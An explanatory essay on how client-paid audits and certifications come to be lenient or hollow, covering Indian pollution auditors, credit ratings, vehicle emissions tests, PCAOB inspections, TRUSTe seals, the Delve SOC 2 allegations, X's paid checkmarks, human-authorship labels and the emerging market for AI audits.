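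To measure how often auditors lied, engineers also re-checked some plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Inventing a reading just under the limit takes no work, and such a reading probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

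Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the reform probably didn't just attract better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between plants. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre among plants whose waste gets no further treatment. These plants averaged 191, against a legal limit of 30.

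Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because an honest report changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

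The size of the fall depends partly on a few plants under the ordinary system that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300 per plant.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay together, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who wasn't re-checked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the work without a higher fee.

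When accuracy pay began, auditors' pollution readings in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group, so the pay may have had an effect. But it began for every auditor in the reformed group at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

An auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) in accuracy pay per audit, far less than $2.5 million. Auditors may also have feared for their licences, but the experiment suggests that penalties don't have to be enormous if plants can't choose their auditors and someone regularly repeats the measurements.

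### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat an observation that the agencies began charging borrowers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Subscribers could copy the ratings for investors who hadn't paid, but a borrower has a reason to pay even when everyone else reads the rating for free.

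Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

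The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 money. (These figures imply a bond of about $51 million.)

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern fits a conflict of interest better than a general improvement in the agency's information. Still, a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, because borrowers who pay can also give the agency private information that might justify a better grade.

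Going back to investor-paid ratings wouldn't remove every conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond loses money if its rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings tended to favour the investors who were paying. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a distorted rating.

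### A third rating agency

Regulators often hope that competition will improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency that had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

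Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. A typical difference in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

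Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduces the future profits that a good reputation protects, so in DeAngelo's terms, the agency has less to lose. This need not happen in every market. They mention research on insurance ratings that found an improvement when S&P entered a market with only one established agency.

The result for corporate bonds is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but adjusted differently for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a different competitor, DBRS, did. The evidence that paying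 customers influence ratings seems stronger than the evidence that a third agency makes the problem worse.

### Shopping for a good rating

Credit ratings failed worst on bonds backed by home loans. Many of these bonds were rated AAA before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main rating agencies wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes this message and models how such ratings could arise.

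In the model, the bond's issuer sees a proposed rating and pays only if it decides to publish that rating. A bad rating therefore earns the agency nothing. The agency inflates the rating if its fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation.

Suppose a rating agency believes a bond is bad. Such beliefs are right 80% of the time, and half of all bad bonds default, so a false good rating has a 40% chance of being exposed. If exposure would cost the agency $1 million in future profits, lying costs it $400,000 on average, and it will lie for any fee above that. In a boom, perhaps only one bad bond in ten defaults. The chance of exposure then falls to 8%, and the agency will lie for any fee above $80,000.

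This is the same comparison of *q* × *R* with *p* × *L*, but it shows that the chance of detection can fall just when business is growing. The model overstates the agencies' risk of being caught, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. In practice, an agency can usually say it made an honest mistake.

Even honest agencies can produce misleading ratings if issuers choose which ones to publish. Suppose half of all bonds are good, and an agency judges any bond correctly 80% of the time. With one agency, 80% of the bonds rated good are good. With two such agencies, suppose the issuer publishes a good rating if it gets at least one. A good bond gets one 96% of the time and a bad bond 36% of the time, so only about 73% of the bonds with a published good rating are good. If issuers had to publish both ratings, 94% of the bonds with two good ratings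 would be good.

A second rating agency adds information, but it also gives issuers another chance at a good grade. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a wide range of assumptions, investors and issuers together do better with one agency than with two. The harm comes through investors who take ratings at face value, since other investors understand the incentives and discount the ratings.

Shopping for ratings matters less for ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn point out that Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer asks. The agencies can do this because companies publish their accounts, but the issuer of a bundle of loans can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding details of the loans.

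In 2008, the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but not the issuer's ability to shop for a better one. Ending that would also require publishing every rating an issuer requested. An agency that gets its fee regardless has less reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator should oversee its methods too.

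### Emissions tests

Investors at least want accurate ratings. A driver who takes an old car for an emissions test usually just wants it to pass, because other people breathe most of the exhaust.

New York State licenses private garages to do vehicle emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition. A garage earns little from the test itself, but a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year in repairs.

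The effect was stronger for cars whose tests were easier to fake. Cars built before 1996 had no onboard computer suitable for the newer test, so garages measured their tailpipe exhaust, and a dishonest mechanic could test a cleaner car instead. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

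But Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) estimate in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that one more competitor in New York changed the pass rate, normally 93%, by less than 0.1 percentage points. They argue that New York garages already had so many competitors that another made little difference.

Chile offers a better test, because its government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. Barahona and colleagues studied over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the existing firm's emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so it rejected only about half as many polluting cars. The rise was largest where a monopoly ended, and it began at least six months before the competitor opened.

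A monopoly inspector is unlikely to lose business by failing a car, because the driver has nowhere else to go, so *q* in the formula is close to zero. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose that firms compete to be the only inspector in an area. Any scheme that lets the inspected party choose among approved checkers, including some proposals for licensed AI certifiers, risks giving those checkers a reason to be lenient.

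Air pollution near the Chilean stations rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. This probably overstates the effect of lenient tests, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was growing, which could also have raised pollution. Road accidents didn't rise. A driver who passes a safety check with bad brakes may still notice them and get them fixed, but has no such reason to fix the exhaust.

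Even the lenient tests are worth having. Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with monopoly inspectors, but would be 56% higher with no tests. The existing tests therefore cut emissions by about 16%, while stricter ones would cut them by about 36%. The current programme's benefits are 3.6 times its costs. These calculations are rough, but they suggest that a client-paid check shouldn't be dismissed just because it misses a lot.

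### When the client wants a strict auditor

Company audits produce more mixed results, partly because some clients benefit from a strict auditor, while those with something to hide prefer a lax one. Suppose a sound company wants to borrow $100 million. If lenders trust its auditor enough to charge 0.1 percentage points less interest, the company saves $100,000 a year, so it might reasonably pay an extra $50,000 for that auditor.

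Erinc and Pettinicchio studied how companies choose auditors and found that clients prefer firms that do better in official inspections. This gives some support to the claim that markets will pay for good checking, but companies also have to be able to tell which auditors are good. They can't tell from a clean report alone, because an audit is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they receive it.

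To help with this problem after Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

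PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 34% of inspected audits in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the share was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be accurate, and the inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't mean that 39% of company accounts are wrong. But an auditor who hasn't gathered the evidence can't know whether the accounts are accurate. DeAngelo would predict the lower rate at the largest firms, though those firms also have more staff and better training.

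### BF Borgers

In May 2024, the SEC accused BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients, of a "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC said the firm's staff copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed it off as new work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. Both accepted a permanent ban on auditing listed companies.

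The fines come to about $9,300 per filing. If skipping the work saved more than that per filing, the fines alone wouldn't have removed the profit, even if the firm had been certain to get caught. The ban was probably the heavier penalty because it ended all the firm's future income from these clients.

The SEC said that BF Borgers also misled its clients about the quality of its work, and they had to find new auditors at short notice. Some may have wanted only a cheap signature to satisfy the law, but others could have believed they were getting a real audit. Either way, the firm had the same opportunity as the auditors in Gujarat, who could charge for measurements they hadn't taken.

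### Which safeguards do the work

Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors needed licences and could lose them, but this wasn't enough. The reform added an independent person to repeat the measurements and took the auditor's payment and assignment out of the plant's control. PCAOB inspections provide an independent check on company audits. Investors provide another safeguard, because they can demand a higher return from a company whose auditor they distrust. Emissions tests lack that safeguard, since nobody charges a driver more for using a lenient garage.

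Reputation helps too, but only if clients or investors eventually learn which auditors were wrong. That takes years for a long-term bond rating and may never happen for a vehicle emissions test. Outside re-checks reveal errors sooner and don't rely on the auditor's customers to notice them. But neither the auditor nor a client who wants an easy pass has much reason to pay for them.

The American inspection system has been under political pressure. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, but the head of the PCAOB left in July at the request of the SEC's chairman. In January 2026, the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman and several new board members, and approved a smaller PCAOB budget for the year.

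Moving inspections to another agency with a smaller budget could make auditors less honest if they come to expect fewer inspections. If the chance of detection in the first example fell from 2% to 1%, the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest would double to $5 million. Auditors might stay honest, though, if the smaller budget funded better-chosen inspections.

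## How certificates come to prove little

Even an honest checker can issue a nearly worthless pass if the check covers too little. Suppose a document makes 100 factual claims and two are false. The checker picks ten at random, judges each one correctly, and passes the document if all ten are true. The document passes only if both false claims are among the 90 left unchecked, and the chance of that is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81%.

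Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a reader should believe after such a pass. Let *p* be the reader's confidence, before the check, that the document contains no false claims. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty document passes. After a pass, the reader's confidence should be

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

They call this the predictive value of a pass. In the example, a pass moves a reader who starts at 50% to only 55%. The table varies the length of the document, with the same ten checks and two false claims.

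| Claims in the document | Chance that the faulty document passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 81% |
| 50 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 81% | 55% |
| 500 | 96% | 51% |

The checker does the same work in every row and reports the same clean result. A writer who wants to get a false claim past the checker can therefore surround it with true but unimportant claims, which AI can now produce almost for free.

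To keep confidence at 80%, the checker has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Keeping it at 90% takes checking 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. If AI makes reports ten times as long, checking has to grow roughly tenfold for a pass to justify the same confidence.

How confident a reader needs to be depends on the stakes. If using a sound report earns a client $1,000 and using a faulty one costs $3,000, the client should use the report only when at least 75% confident that it is sound. Ten clean checks give that much confidence in the 20-claim report but not in the 50-claim one.

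Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. Each document contained two false claims, and a simulated checker examined five claims per document. Documents with 10 claims passed 22% of the time, and those with 80 passed 88% of the time. But the checker took its answers from the labels, so the results could hardly have differed from the formula. The test confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how real fact-checkers perform.

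The effect is also much weaker if the number of errors grows with the document's length. When a fifth of the claims in every faulty document were false, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. This may be closer to how AI models behave, since a model that makes occasional mistakes will make more of them in a longer text. But a longer document is then also less likely to be free of errors. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, a 20-claim document is error-free 82% of the time and a 100-claim document only 37%. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that every document, whatever its length, starts with a 50% chance of being error-free.

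### When all the badges look the same

Most buyers don't know how many claims the checker looked at. They see a badge.

Suppose half of all products are sound and worth $1,000 to a buyer, and the other half are faulty and worth nothing. Two certifiers both pass every sound product, but the careful one also passes 10% of the faulty products, while the lax one passes 90%. Buyers who can tell the two certificates apart will pay about $909 for a product with the careful certifier's certificate and $526 for one with the lax certifier's.

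If the badges look alike and each certifier tests the same number of products, buyers will pay $667 for a product with either one. Makers of sound products get $667 whichever certifier they use, so they pick the cheaper one, and makers of faulty products pick the lax one. The careful certifier loses both groups, although its work would be worth $383 per product to sellers if buyers could recognize it. Once it closes, certified products sell for $526, barely more than the $500 they would fetch without any certification.

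An honest certifier with a perfect test may also reveal little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows this in a model where the certifier announces its fee and what it will disclose.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $1,000, spread evenly, and each maker knows what its own product is worth. The only certifier sells a certificate that reads "tested" and nothing else to any maker who pays. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, its maker gets nothing. With a certificate, the maker gets the average value of certified products, which is $500 if every product has one. So every maker will pay up to $500. The certifier collects nearly the whole value of the market, and buyers know no more than before.

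Makers would have received that $500 even without the certifier. They pay only to avoid the suspicion that falls on anyone without a certificate. If some products are harmful and worth less than nothing, the certifier earns more by refusing them, because they lower the average value of the products it certifies. Lizzeri's general result is therefore that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

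Competition can change this. Suppose a second certifier offers to publish each product's exact worth for $100. The maker of a $900 product, who kept nothing after paying the first certifier, now keeps $800. As makers of good products switch, the average value of the products left with the first certifier falls, so more makers switch. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

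That looks like the opposite of what happened in Chile, where a second inspection firm made the first more lenient. But Lizzeri's buyers know each certifier's rule and pay more for a more informative certificate, while Chilean drivers just wanted a pass. Competition between certifiers probably helps only where the people relying on the certificate can tell a strict one from a lax one and reward strictness.

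### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy policies. The websites paid TRUSTe for the seal, as in the client-pays model. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

He took a list of popular websites from an internet provider's records and noted which ones had the seal. He then looked up each site's rating from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software downloaded programs from a site to look for spyware, and entered a new email address in the site's sign-up form to see how much spam arrived. (Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor.)

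SiteAdvisor's tests found that 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. One of the sites with a seal belonged to Direct Revenue, a company notorious for its advertising software.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known bank gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while a site that nobody has reason to trust gains a lot. If the seal is about equally easy for both to get, the dubious site is more likely to buy it. This is the reverse of a costly signal, which works only if bad applicants find it harder to get than good ones do.

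The Better Business Bureau checked applicants more closely before granting another seal of the time, BBBOnLine. Sites with this seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. The contrast suggests that seals don't inevitably attract bad sites, although the two programmes also had different kinds of members.

The comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe. Its seal mainly meant that a site had a privacy policy and followed it, so a site could send its users a lot of spam and still qualify if its policy disclosed this. But few users who saw the word "trust" on a seal would have made that distinction.

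A seal also loses value with age, because a site can change its practices after it passes. Suppose 5% of sound sites go bad each year. After five years without re-checks, about 23% of the sites that started out sound will be bad. If the certifier re-checks every site once a year, catches 80% of the bad ones and removes them, the share of bad sites never goes much above 6%.

TRUSTe told the public that it re-checked every site annually. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped the re-check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. It also objected that TRUSTe let clients describe it as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per missed re-check, which may be less than the re-checks would have cost. In 2017 it paid another $100,000 to settle a case with New York's attorney general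 over its checks on children's websites.

Both settlements came years after Edelman's data, which anyone with a list of members and a set of test results could have collected.

### The report that software buyers ask for

A company that wants to sell software to a large business usually has to show that it will look after the customer's data. In the United States, it typically does this with a SOC 2 report. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, explains how these reports work and why some accountants worry about them.

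Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, and the firm must follow the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The report can cover the security, availability and processing integrity of a vendor's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the data in them. For a "Type I" report, the auditor checks whether the vendor's safeguards, called controls, are well designed. For a "Type II" report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months.

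A SOC 2 report contains much more information than a badge. It describes the vendor's systems, lists the controls, and gives the auditor's test and result for each one, so a careful reader can find out which controls failed. However, the report isn't public. It goes only to customers and others who know enough about the vendor's services to understand it.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence for these reports. The tools are useful because an auditor who can connect directly to a client's systems doesn't need dozens of screenshots. But the sellers aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some have built networks of small accounting firms to sign them, and advertise results in weeks or even hours. In their marketing, they sometimes hint at thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten examiners signed 2,000 reports a year, each examiner would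 have about one working day per report.

Referrals also change the auditor's incentives. In the last section's formula, an auditor who reports a fault risks *R*, the future income from that client. Suppose a tool vendor sends an auditor 300 clients a year at $3,000 each. An auditor who gets a reputation for failing the vendor's customers risks $900,000 a year instead of $3,000. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors with such arrangements to look closely at the contract terms.

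Terry O'Brien, who works for a firm that does these examinations, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Other accountants in the article complain of intense pressure on fees. They all have a stake in this because their firms sell slower, more expensive reports, and the AICPA publishes the magazine. But O'Brien's claim is easy to test by comparing several of a firm's reports.

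The AICPA has since told its inspectors to compare a firm's SOC 2 files with one another. American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must have another firm review samples of their work, usually every three years. In guidance issued in May 2026, the AICPA says that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). If the timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the auditor didn't adapt the work to each client, and the engagement counts as "nonconforming".

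This change is sensible because a copied report can look fine by itself, but it has limits. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, and a bad review usually leads to follow-up work, such as revising the firm's quality system. The AICPA does have experts re-check some reviewers' conclusions. It also planned, from 1 June, to contact review teams before they inspected a firm that does SOC 2 work.

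The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality. The badge might help buyers tell careful auditors from lax ones, but its value would depend on how the AICPA decides who gets it. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, which could make honest reports more useful but wouldn't ensure that auditors do the tests. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) says comments are open until 15 January 2027, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a second proposal, on how reports describe a vendor's systems.

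### The Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sold one of these tools, of faking the whole process. Delve promised to use AI to get a company through SOC 2 in days. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. By July 2025 investors valued it at $300 million, and it later said it had over 1,000 customers.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) was written by someone who says their employer was a Delve client. According to the author, a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed hundreds of clients' draft reports in December 2025. The author and people at other client companies analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak. One sentence about scanning devices for security threats appeared in 493 of them, and so did a garbled sentence about cloud infrastructure.

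The test results are more troubling than the shared descriptions. The author says all 259 Type II reports state that the auditor couldn't test certain controls because the relevant event never happened. According to the reports, no client had a security incident, made significant changes to its key staff, or lost a customer. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. The reports also all omit the same word from the conclusion about security incidents.

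The author alleges that Delve, not the auditors, wrote these conclusions, and that they appeared in the drafts of clients who hadn't yet described their companies. The author also alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that the auditors were Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

Delve denies this. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports its reply of 20 March, in which Delve said that compliance platforms commonly give clients a fixed set of controls, so overlap between reports is expected, and that its templates are "starting points only". It added that clients could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, which other platforms also used. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve has also said that it has "never signed an audit report" and that the auditors are responsible for the final opinions. In a video on 3 April,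 the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign".

Standard templates could explain identical descriptions of controls. They explain identical test results less well, unless those results were placeholder text for an auditor to replace after testing. Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts. The files alone can't show what the auditors did next. To find out, someone would need to compare the signed reports with the auditors' working papers.

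The author's motives are unknown. Sherry notes that some people suspect a link to one of Delve's competitors. The author also admits that their company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a customer false answers. The account is more believable because this admission is embarrassing, but the company's conduct also gave the author a reason to blame Delve.

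The most useful independent evidence comes from Wispr Flow, a client that makes dictation software. It began an internal audit and said it had found gaps "between policy and implementation". That shows its security fell short of its documents, but not that anyone fabricated evidence. An internal audit might find similar gaps at many companies with honest reports. Another client, Bland, hired an independent auditor to look at its materials.

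Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". Delve's chief executive has since apologised to customers, and the company has offered them free re-audits, according to Infinity Compliance. Sherry and The Tech report no finding of fraud by a court, a regulator or an accountancy board.

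IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the allegations are true, clients that relied on flawed reports may be legally liable. Some of these clients handle medical records, and breaking the American law that protects such records can be a crime.

Delve's low price might have warned its clients. The author says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. The lower price was supposed to include a second certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the testing, it would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the audits. But a client that needs a SOC 2 report only to close a sale has little reason to question a low price.

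Its customers may not question it either. According to the author, quite a few large companies just ticked a box without opening the report. Within the same few months, others sent detailed questions and asked to see the results of the penetration test, which the author says never took place. The author's company lost several deals as a result.

### The checkmark on X

Until late 2022, Twitter gave a blue checkmark to public figures and organisations after its staff confirmed who they were. Then the company, now called X, began selling the same symbol for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought a checkmark for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free.

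The $8 fee doesn't work as a costly signal. A fraudster who expects to make $500 by impersonating a bank will pay it, while an ordinary user with nothing to sell may not bother. Showing an identity document takes an honest user a few minutes, but an impostor has to forge or steal one.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its "verified" checkmark. The Commission found that anyone could pay for the checkmark without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission said they may not claim to have done so when they haven't. X has appealed to the EU's General Court.

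Users who had learned over ten years that the checkmark meant a confirmed identity would go on believing it for a while after the meaning changed, so X could charge for the new checkmark without paying for the checks that had earned their trust. This is profitable only until people notice, but many users never read the announcement that a symbol has changed its meaning.

### Labels for human-made work

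Some writers and artists hope that a similar badge will protect them from competition with AI. In *Journalists will have to prove they're human*, Kahn (2026) predicts growing interest in tools that authenticate writing, because AI can imitate a journalist's personality as well as their prose. If buyers want human work and can't recognise it, a trustworthy label ought to be valuable.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To use it, an author signs an agreement and declares that a person wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. The book then appears in a public database. The Guild relies on the author's word and doesn't inspect drafts. It owns the trademark and can take legal action over misuse, but only after someone discovers it.

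Other labels require even less. The "Not By AI" badge is for creators whose work is, by their own estimate, at least 90% human-made.

These labels could still be accurate for now, since most authors who apply probably care about the subject and are telling the truth. But if the labels start to raise sales, they will also attract people who are lying, as TRUSTe's seal attracted sites that needed to look respectable. Outsiders would have difficulty checking the claims, because AI detectors make mistakes and someone who can generate a novel can also generate rough drafts.

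Someone would also have to pay for the checking. Suppose a trustworthy label lets an author charge 25 cents more for a novel that sells 2,000 copies. The extra $500 would pay for ten hours of an inspector's time, at $50 an hour, to check a year of the author's work. A painter whose canvas sells for $20,000 could afford a much better check, and so could a publisher certifying its whole process instead of each book.

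Experiments find that people prefer work they believe is human. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated pictures, each randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People rated the pictures with the human label higher on liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the difference in ratings came from the labels rather than the pictures.

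Porter and Machery (2024) found something similar for poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Non-experts correctly identified a poem's origin only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They preferred the AI poems when they didn't know which were which, but rated a poem lower when told that an AI had written it.

Unlike paying a premium, however, giving a rating costs nothing. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated Stories*, asked people to read the first half of a short story by ChatGPT. Half of the readers thought a human novelist had written it. Those who knew it was by an AI called it more predictable and less authentic. Yet both groups were willing to give up the same amount of pay and time to read the ending. Afterwards, about 40% of participants said they would pay less for an AI story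 than for a human one.

This is one experiment with one story, and people who already want to know how a story ends may not care who wrote it. They might behave differently when choosing a book in a shop. But the result matches what happened on the stock-image site, where human-made pictures lost sales even though the AI ones had labels. Buyers may well pay more for a painting or a handwritten letter, because part of what they want is the connection to a person. For ordinary text and pictures, though, what people say about human work is poor evidence of what they will pay for it.

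### Who would notice a bad certificate

The buyers who questioned the Delve client probably had more to lose than the ones who ticked a box. Suppose a vendor's bad security adds one percentage point to the chance of a breach. A hospital that would lose $5 million in a breach should be willing to spend up to $50,000 to avoid that vendor, which is more than enough to pay someone to read the report and ask for the test results. A small firm that would lose $10,000 should spend no more than $100. Even in a large company, the person who ticks the box may not be the one who has to deal with the breach.

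The small firm could benefit from the hospital's scrutiny if it knew what the hospital had found. But the hospital has no reason to announce that it has rejected a vendor, and the report is confidential. Each customer normally sees only one report from an auditor and can't tell that 492 others contain the same sentence. Outsiders could compare these reports only because they leaked. If auditors had to publish even their test results, without the sensitive details, anyone could quickly find the copies by comparing them.

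Publishing how many applicants fail would be easier than re-checking a random sample of those that passed, but less informative. A certifier that passes everyone might be lax, or it might be so strict that bad applicants don't apply. Re-checking, which the engineers did in Gujarat and Edelman in effect did for websites, can distinguish the two. If ten of 50 certified sites are bad, it doesn't matter how many applicants the certifier turned away.

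Re-checks protect buyers only if sellers who fail lose their certificates and buyers can see this. A badge is usually a picture on the seller's own website, and the seller can leave it there after the certificate has lapsed. A public register like the Authors Guild's cheaply shows which certificates are current, if buyers look at it. SOC 2 has no such register where customers could see that an auditor had withdrawn a report. In the Delve affair, the only removals outsiders could see were those of Delve from Y Combinator's directory and of its clients' names from its own website.

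## Who buys audits of AI systems

Companies can also pay an outsider to check an AI system. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes the services on sale. An impact assessment predicts how a system will affect people before anyone uses it. In red teaming, testers attack a system to see what harmful output they can get from it. A technical audit measures accuracy or bias, while a compliance audit checks whether the company followed the required procedures.

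According to Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), sellers of AI audits include the big accounting firms, small start-ups that often specialise in one technical question or one law, and publicly accredited bodies. Many advertise "third-party" checks. Groves and her co-authors reserve that term for a checker with no contract with the company it checks, which would exclude most commercial audits.

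### A small industry with a large forecast

The British AI assurance industry employs an estimated 12,500 people. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the industry's value added could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. The government wants to promote the industry, but its roadmap also says that independent firms are a relatively small part of the market and that the quality of what they sell is "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

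The government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their procedures, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. A consortium will write a code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, and an £11 million fund will pay for new methods. These measures should help auditors who want to find faults, but they do little about the client's influence over auditors, which licensing did not prevent in Gujarat.

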